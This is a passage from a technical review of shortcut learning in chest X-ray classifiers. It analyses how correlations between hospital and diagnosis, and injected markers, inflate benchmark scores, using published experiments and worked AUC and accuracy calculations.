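The odds ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so we can also use it to compare these benchmarks with ordinary pooled data. Without resampling, the odds ratio for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert is about 2.9, equivalent to q = 0.63, which is slightly weaker than the weakest setting in the table. But the odds ratio between Mount Sinai and the NIH is about 43, equivalent to q = 0.87, so strong links between hospital and diagnosis also occur in ordinary data.

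The other two measures can be misleading when labels are unbalanced. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built CXRMultisite, a version of the Boston–Stanford dataset, also with q = 0.9, in which only about 1.5% of images are diseased. They report a mutual information of 0.03 and a Cramér's V of 0.32 (for two yes-or-no variables, Cramér's V is the size of the correlation coefficient). These values make the link look weak, yet knowing the hospital changes the odds of disease as much as in a balanced dataset with the same q.

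It is also unclear which hospital supplies most of the pneumonia images in CXRMultisite. Yang and colleagues write that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. But their largest training group has 299,089 images, more than all of CheXpert. The counts fit the opposite arrangement, with MIMIC-CXR supplying most of the healthy images. The group is also larger than the set of frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, so it presumably includes side views.

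### How many images are available

The rarest type of image limits the size of a resampled dataset. Boston has 16,600 pneumonia images and Stanford has 4,700. If Boston supplies a share q of the pneumonia images, the dataset can include at most the smaller of 16,600 / q and 4,700 / (1 − q) of them. If Stanford supplies the share q, the two counts swap places.

| q | Diseased images available, mostly from Boston | Diseased images available, mostly from Stanford |
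|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| 0.65 | 13,400 | 7,200 |
| 0.75 | 18,800 | 6,300 |
| 0.85 | 19,500 | 5,500 |
| 0.90 | 18,400 | 5,200 |
| 0.95 | 17,500 | 4,900 |

These are upper limits, because the test patients must come from the same supply. Healthy images can also run short. If "healthy" means that the labeling tool recorded no finding, CheXpert has only about 17,200 healthy images, and a balanced dataset with q = 0.9 towards Boston and 18,400 diseased images would need 16,600 of them.

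The training set has to stay the same size at every correlation strength. If a researcher used every available image, its size would change along with the correlation. Raising Boston's share of the diseased images from q = 0.5 to q = 0.75 would double the training set, and the extra data might hide the harm from the stronger correlation. If Stanford's share rose instead, the training set would shrink as the correlation grew, so accuracy could fall for either reason. Keeping the size fixed over the full range in both directions allows about 4,900 diseased and 4,900 healthy images, or 9,400 of each if Boston is always the main source of diseased images.

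*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* keeps the size of its training sets nearly constant. Each set contains 5,000 pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 5,000 healthy images from the NIH, plus 50, 250 or 500 conflicting images of each label. The totals are 10,100, 10,500 and 11,000 images, with q at roughly 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91. NIH pneumonia images are scarce. Zech and colleagues counted only 1,353, and the largest design needs 1,100 of them for training, validation and testing.

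One way to get more data is to choose a more common disease. Gowda and colleagues used atelectasis, for which CheXpert has about 29,700 positive images.

Even with a constant total, the number of images that conflict with the shortcut changes with q. Among 18,800 training images, 9,400 conflict at q = 0.5 but only 940 do at q = 0.95. This number probably matters a great deal, since conflicting images are the only ones on which using the hospital makes a model's predictions worse. A dataset of 100,000 images at q = 0.95 has 5,000 of them, more than the 3,500 in a dataset of 10,000 at q = 0.65. Results from datasets of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even at the same q.

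### Four test sets

Gowda and colleagues test each model on four sets of images that it has not seen in training:

| Test set | Their name | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation | Confounded | Both training hospitals, with the same q as in training |
| Balanced | Unconfounded | Both training hospitals, with q = 0.5 |
| Reversed | Reverse-confounded | Both training hospitals, with their roles swapped |
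| Unseen hospital | Unseen | A hospital that supplied no training images |

For their dataset of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images, the unseen hospital is the NIH.

The hospital-only predictor is a hypothetical baseline that is given only an image's hospital and predicts the more likely label. If Boston supplied most of the diseased training images, it labels every Boston image diseased and every Stanford image healthy. It is correct only on aligned images, so its accuracy equals their share of the test set. That share is q on the same-correlation set, 0.5 on the balanced set and 1 − q on the reversed set. At q = 0.9, its accuracy is therefore 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively.

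This result depends on the label proportions. For a Boston image, "diseased" is the more likely label only if πq is greater than (1 − π)(1 − q), which simplifies to π > 1 − q. In CXRMultisite, π is about 0.015 and 1 − q is 0.1, so the best guess from the hospital alone is "healthy" for every image. That guess is right about 98.5% of the time but misses every case of pneumonia.

Real models fall somewhere between using only the hospital and ignoring it. With balanced labels, let a be a model's accuracy on aligned images and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. Since the images within each cell look the same in all three sets, a and c stay the same too, and only their weights change:

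- Same correlation: qa + (1 − q)c
- Balanced: (a + c) / 2
- Reversed: (1 − q)a + qc

For example, a model with a = 0.9 and c = 0.6 scores 87%, 75% and 63% at q = 0.9. Apart from sampling error, the balanced score is halfway between the other two, so any two scores determine the third. Puli and colleagues also tested their models at intermediate strengths, and those accuracies should fall on the same straight line. The gap between the first and last scores is (2q − 1)(a − c), so a stronger correlation in the test sets makes a given reliance on the hospital easier to see.

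A model can score high on the same-correlation set, or on any random split of a single dataset, however much it relies on the shortcut. Guessing by hospital does not help on the balanced set, so a low score there could mean that the model relies on the shortcut, but it could also mean that the disease is hard to see. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a second model on the same number of images with q = 0.5 and comparing the two models' scores on the balanced set.

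The reversed set is the most sensitive to the shortcut, because a model that relies on the hospital enough will do worse than chance there. But a correction method could overshoot and produce a model that treats Boston images as a sign of health. Such a model would do especially well on the reversed set, so good performance there doesn't confirm that a model is unbiased, contrary to what Gowda and colleagues write. Their other criterion, similar scores on all three sets, is better. Fay uses a version of it, counting a model as having avoided the shortcut if its performance doesn't drop on the reversed set. A model that guesses at random would also pass, so the scores have to be well above chance.

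#### Why AUC behaves differently

Gowda and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC compares pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, and the test set determines which hospitals the pairs come from. The hospital-only predictor ranks a pair correctly if the diseased image is from Boston and the healthy one from Stanford, wrongly if it is the other way round, and no better than chance if both are from the same hospital. At q = 0.9, this gives:

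| | Same correlation | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with diseased from Boston, healthy from Stanford | 81% | 25% | 1% |
| Pairs from the same hospital | 18% | 50% | 18% |
| Pairs with diseased from Stanford, healthy from Boston | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| AUC of the hospital-only predictor | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| AUC of a model that ranks perfectly within each hospital but puts every Boston image above every Stanford one | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

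The predictor's AUC equals its accuracy. A low AUC on the reversed set is weak evidence about a model's medical knowledge. As the last row shows, a model can distinguish sick from healthy patients perfectly within each hospital and still have an AUC of 0.19, because most of the sick-healthy pairs used to compute AUC contain patients from different hospitals.

More generally, the AUC of the hospital-only predictor is (1 + s₁ − s₀) / 2, where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of diseased and healthy images that come from the high-rate hospital. This gives 0.857 for all the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH before resampling. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a predictor on their test images.

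#### The unseen hospital

A test at a third hospital is closest to what happens when another hospital buys a model, but its results are the hardest to interpret. All the images come from one place, so the model can't use the hospital to tell the sick from the healthy, but the equipment and patients also differ from those in the training data. Gowda and colleagues accept that performance may fall there even for a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

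The opposite error can occur if a model treats every image from the new hospital as if it came from Boston and raises its estimate of disease for all of them. The ranking of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too, even though the model now finds disease in too many people. Reporting accuracy or the average predicted probability alongside AUC would reveal this error.

#### The size of the test sets

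Small test sets can make all these comparisons unreliable. Puli and colleagues' reversed set has 400 images, so at q = 0.9 two of its four cells contain about 20 images each. If a model's true accuracy in one of those cells were 50%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The set is large enough to measure average accuracy but far too small to measure worst-group accuracy. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning* instead takes 400 test images from each cell, which reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. Reweighting the cells then gives the accuracy at any other value of q.

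Pneumonia images are scarce even before resampling. CheXpert's original test split had only eight, and Janizek and colleagues had to move 92 more into it. They can also be scarce at the unseen hospital. Zech and colleagues' Indiana collection had only 39.

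## What models did on the resampled datasets

In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained three pneumonia models: one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each model on new patients from these two hospitals and on the Indiana images, which none of the models had been trained on. Each score below is an AUC, the share of sick-healthy pairs in which the model ranks the sick patient as more likely to have pneumonia.

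| Training data | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 is by far the highest in the table, but the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. Its score on the combined set can exceed both because the combined set also contains pairs of patients from different hospitals. These pairs are easy to rank by hospital, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai images show pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH images do. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

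A short calculation shows how the model ranked the mixed pairs. In the two collections together, 73% of all sick-healthy pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Another 18% come entirely from Mount Sinai, 7% come entirely from the NIH, and in the remaining 2% the sick patient is from the NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai. If the test set has the same proportions, then

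0.931 = 0.73 · A + 0.18 · 0.805 + 0.07 · 0.733 + 0.02 · B

where A and B are the shares of the two kinds of mixed pair that the model ranks correctly. Whatever the value of B, A has to be at least 98%. The model was nearly perfect at ranking sick Mount Sinai patients above healthy NIH patients, but it was right only 73% to 81% of the time when both patients came from the same hospital.

A shortcut doesn't explain all of this. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images had no way of learning that pneumonia is rarer at the NIH, yet the same calculation gives it an A of about 90%. Healthy NIH patients may have had clearer lungs, since most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to go to the X-ray room, while Zech and colleagues believe that many NIH patients were outpatients. But training on both hospitals raised A from about 90% to at least 98% without improving the ranking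 within either hospital, which is the effect a hospital shortcut would have.

The model's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana (P = 0.001), and this drop is often the headline result. But 0.815 was the highest of the three Indiana scores, so there is no sign that pooling made the model worse there. The pooled test score overstated how well the model would do elsewhere. Zech and colleagues set a threshold on each test set so that the model caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it raised false alarms for 29% of healthy patients in the pooled test set and 77% in Indiana.

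### Changing only the rates of disease

If the pooled score was high because pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, the advantage should disappear when the rates are equal. To test this, Zech and colleagues built the five cohorts of 20,000 patients described above and trained a new model on each. In every cohort, 5% of patients have pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changes. The brackets in the last two columns give 95% confidence intervals.

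| Cohort (rate at NIH / Mount Sinai) | AUC of the hospital-only predictor | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe (9.9% / 0.1%) | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |
| NIH mild (9% / 1%) | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| Balanced (5% / 5%) | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| Mount Sinai mild (1% / 9%) | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
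| Mount Sinai severe (0.1% / 9.9%) | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |

The AUCs for the hospital-only predictor come from the formula given earlier, (1 + s₁ − s₀) / 2. In the NIH severe cohort, the NIH supplies 99% of the sick patients (s₁) and 47.4% of the healthy ones (s₀), so the AUC is (1 + 0.990 − 0.474) / 2 = 0.758.

The internal results leave little doubt that the models used the hospital to predict the diagnosis. The balanced model scored about the same at the training hospitals as in Indiana (P = 0.88). Every model trained on an unbalanced cohort scored higher than the balanced model at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana.

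The severe models also scored close to what a model would score if it made full use of the hospital. In a severe cohort, 52% of sick-healthy pairs combine a sick patient from the high-rate hospital with a healthy one from the other, and 47.5% come from a single hospital. If a model ranked all the mixed pairs correctly, and ranked patients within a hospital as well as a model trained only there, its AUC would be about 0.52 + 0.475 × 0.80 = 0.90 when Mount Sinai has the high rate and 0.52 + 0.475 × 0.75 = 0.88 when the NIH does. The measured AUCs were 0.899 and 0.849. Pneumonia was easier to rank at Mount Sinai, which would also explain why AUCs were higher when Mount Sinai had the high rate.

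Training on the severe cohorts did almost nothing to discourage a model from using the hospital to predict the diagnosis. Only ten sick patients came from the low-rate hospital, and with 70% of patients used for training, about seven of them were in the training set as counterexamples to this shortcut.

On the Indiana images, the AUC falls with each increase in imbalance, in both directions, as expected if models learn the shortcut in place of real signs of disease. But Indiana has only 39 pneumonia images, and all five confidence intervals overlap. The significance tests compare each model's internal score with its Indiana score, but don't compare Indiana scores between models. The experiment shows that a correlation inflates the internal score, but only suggests that it also makes a model worse at other hospitals.

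Converting through the odds ratio gives q = 0.76 for the mild cohorts and q = 0.91 for the severe ones. The mild correlation was enough to distort internal AUC and produced most of the gain, 0.068 out of 0.110 in the NIH direction and 0.121 out of 0.160 in the Mount Sinai direction.

### Atelectasis at four correlation strengths

Gowda and colleagues provided stronger evidence of harm in 2021 with MIMIC-CXP, their mixture of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images. The label is atelectasis, and MIMIC-CXR supplies 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% of the diseased images. As that share rose, models with standard training did worse on both the balanced and the reversed test sets. Models trained on rebalanced data scored almost the same at every share.

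The exact AUCs for q = 0.95 are below. For the second row, Gowda and colleagues repeated the scarcer images until each label was equally common at both hospitals. For the third, they drew images at random with weights meant to achieve the same balance, so each conflicting image was 19 times as likely to be drawn as each aligned one. For the fourth, they left the data unchanged but gave the network the hospital each image came from.

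| Training | Balanced test set | Reversed test set | Unseen hospital (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| Scarce images repeated | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Weighted resampling | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Standard, with the hospital as an extra input | 0.593 | 0.075 | not applicable |
| Hospital-only predictor | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The rebalanced models provide a baseline that the other experiments lack. They reached about 0.74 on every test set from the same supply of images, so atelectasis is visible enough for a network to learn. The standard model's low scores must therefore come from the correlation.

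Giving the network the hospital as an extra input changed the scores by less than 0.02. This suggests the network was already getting nearly all the hospital information it could use from the pixels.

#### Two kinds of damage

An AUC of 0.091 looks like a model that has learned the disease backwards, but most of the pairs in the reversed set compare a sick Stanford patient with a healthy Boston one. The two test scores make it possible to separate these pairs from the rest. Let A be the share of pairs ranked correctly when the sick patient is from Boston and the healthy one from Stanford, B the share when it is the other way round, and w the share when both patients are from the same hospital. At q = 0.95, the proportions of the pairs give two equations:

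- Balanced: 0.581 = 0.25A + 0.50w + 0.25B
- Reversed: 0.091 = 0.0025A + 0.095w + 0.9025B

The two equations have three unknowns, so solving them requires an assumption. A should be close to 1, because in those pairs the hospital and the disease both push the model towards the correct ranking. Setting A = 1 gives w = 0.65 and B = 0.03, which means the model ranked 65% of pairs correctly within one hospital but almost always ranked a healthy Boston patient above a sick Stanford patient.

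The estimate of 0.65 is close to the measured AUC of 0.643 at the NIH. All NIH patients come from one hospital, so every NIH pair is a same-hospital pair. The calculation did not use the NIH images.

The correlation therefore made the model rank patients by hospital and left it worse at recognising atelectasis, with an AUC of about 0.65 instead of 0.74 within a single hospital. A clinic could correct the first problem by setting a separate threshold for each hospital, but not the second, because the order of patients within each hospital would stay the same. The gap of 0.10 at the NIH is better evidence of harm at an outside hospital than Zech and colleagues' Indiana results, because it is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.036 for standard training and 0.005 for repeated images.

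None of this would be visible in an ordinary test, where the test set has the same correlation as the training set. With the same values of A, B and w, the model's AUC on such a test set would be about 0.96, well above the rebalanced models' 0.74.

#### Why the reversed curve is so steep

The fall in AUC on the reversed set exaggerates how quickly reliance on the hospital grows with q, because the test set also changes with q. The share of pairs in the reversed set that consist of a sick Stanford patient and a healthy Boston one rises from 42% at q = 0.65 to 90% at q = 0.95. The model above, trained at q = 0.95, would have an AUC of 0.43 instead of 0.09 if it were tested on the reversed set for q = 0.65. The balanced set is the same at every q, so it better shows how much the training correlation matters.

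Even on the balanced set, the curve reflects both a stronger correlation and fewer training images that conflict with it. Gowda and colleagues did not vary one without the other, so we can't tell from their results which matters more.

#### Harder tasks, larger losses

Gowda and colleagues ran the same experiment on four other image datasets, including microscope slides of tumours from several hospitals and satellite photographs of richer and poorer areas. They fixed q at 0.95 and measured the difference between the balanced and reversed scores. The difference was larger for tasks on which a model did worse even without any correlation. This fits the suggestion by Compton and colleagues that pooling harms detection of pneumonia more than cardiomegaly because pneumonia is harder to see. But the five datasets also differ in the kind of image and shortcut, so difficulty is only one possible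 explanation. A better test of the effect of difficulty would use several findings from the same two hospitals at the same q.

### Pneumonia at 32 × 32 pixels

Puli and colleagues built another dataset in 2021, in which 90% of the pneumonia images in the training data come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones come from CheXpert. They set aside a fifth of the 12,446 training images for validation. About 1,000 of the remaining images go against the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. The test set has 400 images and reverses that correlation. Half the images in each set show pneumonia, and every image is 32 × 32 pixels.

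Over ten runs, models with standard training averaged 89% accuracy on held-out images with the same correlation between hospital and diagnosis as the training data. They averaged 37% on images with the correlation reversed, where random guessing would give 50%.

Puli and colleagues also trained models with a method that reduces the influence of the hospital without using any hospital labels. It relies on a border four pixels wide, which takes up 44% of such a small image but shows little of the lungs. The version that worked best has three steps:

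1. Train a network to predict pneumonia from the border alone. If it succeeds, it must be using something other than signs of the disease, such as traces of the hospital.
2. Give each training image the weight p(y) / p(y | border). If the border suggests a 90% probability of pneumonia, an image that does show pneumonia gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and a healthy one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. After weighting, the border no longer predicts the label.
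3. Train the classifier on the weighted images, with a penalty if its features still carry information about the border.

This model scored 75% on data with the training correlation and 61% on data with the correlation reversed. Another version, which used artificially generated X-rays instead of the weighting, scored 70% and 41%.

#### Accuracy on aligned and conflicting images

The two scores for each model are enough to estimate its accuracy on aligned images, a, and on conflicting images, c. The held-out images are 90% aligned and the reversed set is 10% aligned, so for standard training

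0.9a + 0.1c = 0.89 and 0.1a + 0.9c = 0.37

Adding the equations gives a + c = 1.26. Subtracting them gives 0.8(a − c) = 0.52, so a − c = 0.65. Therefore, a = 95.5% and c = 30.5%.

| Training | Training correlation | Reversed | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Implied accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89% | 37% | 95.5% | 30.5% | 63% |
| Generated images | 70% | 41% | 74% | 37% | 56% |
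| Weighting by the border | 75% | 61% | 77% | 59% | 68% |
| Hospital-only predictor | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that images in a given cell are equally hard in both sets. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, the held-out images included other X-rays of patients in the training set, whom the model might recognise. The calculation also assumes that both labels are equally common, which Puli and colleagues ensured.

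Puli and colleagues measured the weighted model's accuracy on held-out images after applying the weights from step 2, which should roughly imitate a balanced test set. The accuracy was 68%, the same as the calculated value. This match would be a coincidence unless the border revealed the hospital fairly well.

The standard model misclassified about 70% of conflicting images. The best measure of its reliance on the hospital is the 65-point gap between its error rates on conflicting and aligned images, because a model that ignored the hospital would have similar error rates on both, even if pneumonia were hard to see. Weighting by the border reduced the gap to about 17 points. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from traces of the hospital in the middle of the image.

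Even with the same correlation as in training, the standard model scored 89%, slightly below the hospital-only predictor's 90%. Looking at the lungs gained it 3 points on conflicting images but lost it 4 on aligned ones. At this resolution, the lungs seem to offer little usable evidence of pneumonia, but Dack and Dai found that the hospital is still easy to recognise in images shrunk to the same size. The low resolution may therefore make the shortcut look stronger than it would be at normal size. How much stronger is unknown, because Puli and colleagues didn't train a reference model on balanced data. They trained one for a dataset of birds, but argued that this was impossible for the X-rays because neither hospital records all the factors that link the image to the label.

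Puli and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. The test set has about 180 images in each conflicting cell, which is enough to compare sick Stanford patients with healthy Boston ones, but only about 20 in each aligned cell.

### CXRMultisite

Yang and colleagues built CXRMultisite, a much larger version of this dataset, for SubpopBench, their 2023 benchmark, which compares training methods on 12 datasets. CXRMultisite has 338,134 training images, 19,891 validation images and 39,781 test images. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, another widely used image classifier, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. They tried 16 randomly chosen settings for each method, then ran the best one three times.

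Yang and colleagues give the size of the largest and smallest training groups. The other two follow from the 90% rule:

| Training group | Images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, healthy | 299,089 | 88.5% |
| Stanford, healthy | about 33,300 | 9.8% |
| Stanford, pneumonia | about 5,170 | 1.5% |
| Boston, pneumonia | 574 | 0.2% |

The counts fit the reverse of Yang and colleagues' description, so the table swaps their hospital names. The totals also fit the swapped names. Including the validation and test images, the largest group has about 352,000 images, close to the about 351,000 images in MIMIC-CXR without a positive pneumonia label. The larger pneumonia group has about 6,080 images, close to the about 6,060 positive images in CheXpert. The dataset appears to include every healthy image from Boston and every pneumonia image from Stanford, plus enough pneumonia images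 from Boston and healthy images from Stanford to make q = 0.9.

#### A cluster of scores near 50%

The main results table lists 17 methods that had no access to hospital labels. Standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 50.1%, and the best method has 61.8%. Eight of the 17 fall between 50.0% and 50.2%, which suggests they learned the same thing.

The appendix resolves part of the puzzle by reporting several measures for each method, including average accuracy across the two labels and average accuracy across the four groups. The table below shows some of these measures, along with their values for two hypothetical predictors. Classifier retraining, the best method in the main table, trains a network in the standard way and then refits its prediction layer on equal numbers of examples with each label.

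| Model, without hospital labels | All images | Average of the two labels | Average of the four groups | Worst group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notional: always "healthy" | 98.3% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Standard training | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.931 |
| Notional: "pneumonia" for Stanford, "healthy" for Boston | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Each label weighted equally | 89.5% | 90.3% | 50.5% | 0.3% | 0.932 |
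| Classifier retraining | 90.4% | 90.2% | 51.2% | 1.1% | 0.933 |

Standard training produced a model that labels every image healthy. Eight methods score near 50% in the main table, and the same eight are the only ones that average between 50% and 52% over the two labels in the appendix. All eight give nearly every image the same label, which is "healthy" for six of them and "pneumonia" for the other two.

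Standard training ends up there because pneumonia is so rare that even a Stanford image has only a 13% chance of showing it. The model still uses the hospital, however, because its AUC of 0.931 is higher than the 0.90 it would get by ranking on hospital alone. If it ranks every sick Stanford patient above every healthy Boston one, an AUC of 0.931 implies that it ranks about 67% of same-hospital pairs correctly, close to the 65% calculated for atelectasis.

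Methods that give both labels equal weight correct for the rarity of pneumonia but not for its correlation with the hospital. With equal weights, a Stanford image has a 90% chance of showing pneumonia and a Boston image a 10% chance, so the best guess from the hospital alone changes from "always healthy" to "pneumonia if Stanford, healthy if Boston". Most of the other nine methods come within about two percentage points of a hypothetical predictor that follows this new rule, on every accuracy measure. Equal weighting made the models' dependence on the hospital visible in their predictions but did not reduce it.

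The main table's figures for CXRMultisite don't match any measure in the appendix, which doesn't explain them. The main table lists a worst-group accuracy of 50.1% for a model that gives every image the same label. Such a model gets every image in two of the four groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy must be 0%, as the appendix reports. For classifier retraining, the main table lists 61.8% and the appendix 1.1%. The main table may mix different measures, because its figures for Living17, a dataset of animal photographs, are what the appendix calls average accuracy. The appendix figures are consistent with one another and with the design of the dataset, so they are more credible. By those figures, no method without hospital labels came close to 50% in its worst group.

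#### Results with hospital labels

Yang and colleagues also ran 19 methods with the hospital labels available. Standard training, which doesn't use them, still had 0.0% accuracy in its worst group. A variant of classifier retraining did best, with 27.8% accuracy in the worst group, 58.7% averaged over the four groups and an AUC of 0.81. Its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs.

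Even the best method did worse in its worst group than a coin toss, which would be right about 50% of the time in every group. This result is also optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the test set. A likely reason for the failure is that any method that tries to balance the four groups has to learn what pneumonia looks like in Boston from 574 images, while it has 299,089 healthy images from the same hospital. Gowda and colleagues' rebalanced models did well at a stronger correlation, but with a more common finding and equally frequent labels. The poor results therefore reflect the combination of extreme rarity and a shortcut more than the general difficulty of correcting for the hospital.

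Accuracy on the smallest group is also hard to measure precisely. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains only about 68 Boston patients with pneumonia, so an accuracy near 28% would have a standard error of about 5 points from sampling alone.

One of Yang and colleagues' main recommendations also works less well on CXRMultisite. When no group labels are available, they suggest choosing the version of a model with the highest accuracy on its worse label. Across their 12 datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy only 2.4 points below the best possible choice, but on CXRMultisite the gap was 6.9 points, the largest of any dataset. The validation images have the same correlation as the training images, so a model that uses only the hospital scores well by this criterion, with 90% accuracy on both labels.

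## Adding text markers and other artificial signals

Resampling is limited by how many images each hospital has for each diagnosis. Injected markers, which are symbols, text or other signals that researchers add to radiographs, avoid this limit because any image can carry one. The researchers also know exactly which pixels make up the shortcut.

### Designing a marker

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) added three kinds of markers to CheXpert images, all imitating artifacts in real radiographs: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted area that hides part of the lower image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) used abstract markers: a small square in a fixed position, a small square whose position varied between images,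 and faint random noise over the whole radiograph.

Classifiers usually shrink a radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels, so small print may blur away, and cropping may remove a marker in the corner. A large marker survives both but can cover anatomy. Contrast affects how readily a network learns the marker. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) added patches to images of handwritten digits and found that stronger patches more closely matched the patterns a network learns most easily.

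Researchers also choose how often the marker appears and how often it agrees with the label by setting s₁, the share of diseased images with the marker, and s₀, the share of healthy images with it. A predictor that uses only the marker has an AUC of (1 + s₁ − s₀) / 2, the same formula as for the hospital-only predictor. Sun and colleagues added the marker to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with cardiomegaly and to none of the others, so marker-only AUCs range from 0.50 to 1.00. Even at 20%, every marked image shows cardiomegaly, so training never penalizes a network for predicting cardiomegaly when the marker is present.

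### A symbol for each of five findings

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, included wrong marks as well. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion, and gave each finding its own symbol. Marking took two random steps:

1. They selected each training image for marking with probability 0.9.
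2. With probability 0.9, a selected image got correct marks, meaning the symbol of every finding the patient had. Otherwise it got wrong marks, meaning the symbols of all the findings the patient did not have.

Overall, 81% of images had correct marks, 9% had wrong marks and 10% were left unmarked. For any one finding, the symbol therefore appears on 81% of diseased images and 9% of healthy ones. The odds ratio is 43, equivalent to q = 0.87. This association is about as strong as the natural link between hospital and pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH, although Palepu and Beam think their associations are stronger than those in a typical dataset.

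However, the five symbols are more informative together than separately. If 17% of training images show cardiomegaly, as in the Boston frontal images, then only about 65% of images with the cardiomegaly symbol show the condition. But if that symbol appears alone, either the marks are correct and the patient has only cardiomegaly, or they are wrong and the patient has all four other findings. If the first kind of patient is 50 times as common as the second, the odds of cardiomegaly are 9 × 50 = 450 to 1.

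Palepu and Beam tested on 234 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labeled by consensus. For each finding, they made a "Shortcut" test set by adding that finding's symbol to every image with the finding, and an "Adversarial" test set by adding it to every image without the finding. No test image had more than one symbol. A model that used only the symbol to predict the finding would have an AUC of 1 on the Shortcut set and 0 on the Adversarial set.

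Palepu and Beam compared an ordinary supervised network (a CNN), trained on the five labels, with CLIP, which learned from images and reports without the labels. CLIP turns an image and a report into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar if the image and report belong together. To detect a finding with CLIP, they measured how similar an image's list was to the average list for 50 reports from patients with only that finding.

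They then trained every model further on 1% of CheXpert's training images, without symbols. The table shows AUCs averaged over the five findings.

| Model | Original test images | Shortcut | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, unmarked training images | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| CNN, marked training images | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, unmarked training images | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
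| CLIP, marked training images | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The CNN trained on images with symbols almost always followed the symbol, yet it did as well on the original images as the CNN that had never seen one. It had learned to recognise the findings but did not use them when a symbol was present. The hospital shortcut in Gowda and colleagues' experiment did more lasting damage, as it also worsened the ranking of patients within one hospital. This is probably because a tenth of Palepu and Beam's training images had no symbol, so the CNN had to learn what disease looks like from those, whereas every radiograph comes from some hospital.

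Palepu and Beam conclude that CLIP relies less on the symbols and "forgets" them faster. The first claim has some support, though before further training CLIP still ranked 83% of pairs wrongly on the Adversarial sets. The second rests on an unequal comparison, because CLIP began the further training with a new prediction layer, while the CNN kept the one it had trained on marked images. Replacing the CNN's layer too would have been a fairer test. Training on images without symbols also doesn't push a network to stop using them, because its response to a symbol never affects the penalty.

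### Scoring the same radiograph twice

An AUC near 0 on the Adversarial sets shows that the symbol nearly always outweighs the disease, but not by how much. Injection allows a more direct measurement. Researchers can score a radiograph x, add the marker and score it again:

effect(x) = f(x with marker) − f(x without marker)

The rest of the image is identical, so the marker must have caused any difference. Resampling does not allow this comparison, because no radiograph comes from both Boston and Stanford.

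Here is an invented example with three patients:

| Patient | Probability of disease without marker | With marker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 39% | +34 points |
| B | 30% | 84% | +54 points |
| C | 80% | 98% | +18 points |

The marker raises the predicted probability of disease by an average of 35 percentage points. It multiplies the odds by 12 for all three patients, but the probability changes most for patient B, who started closest to 50%. Reporting the change in odds as well keeps readers from mistaking this larger change for a difference in how the model treats the patients.

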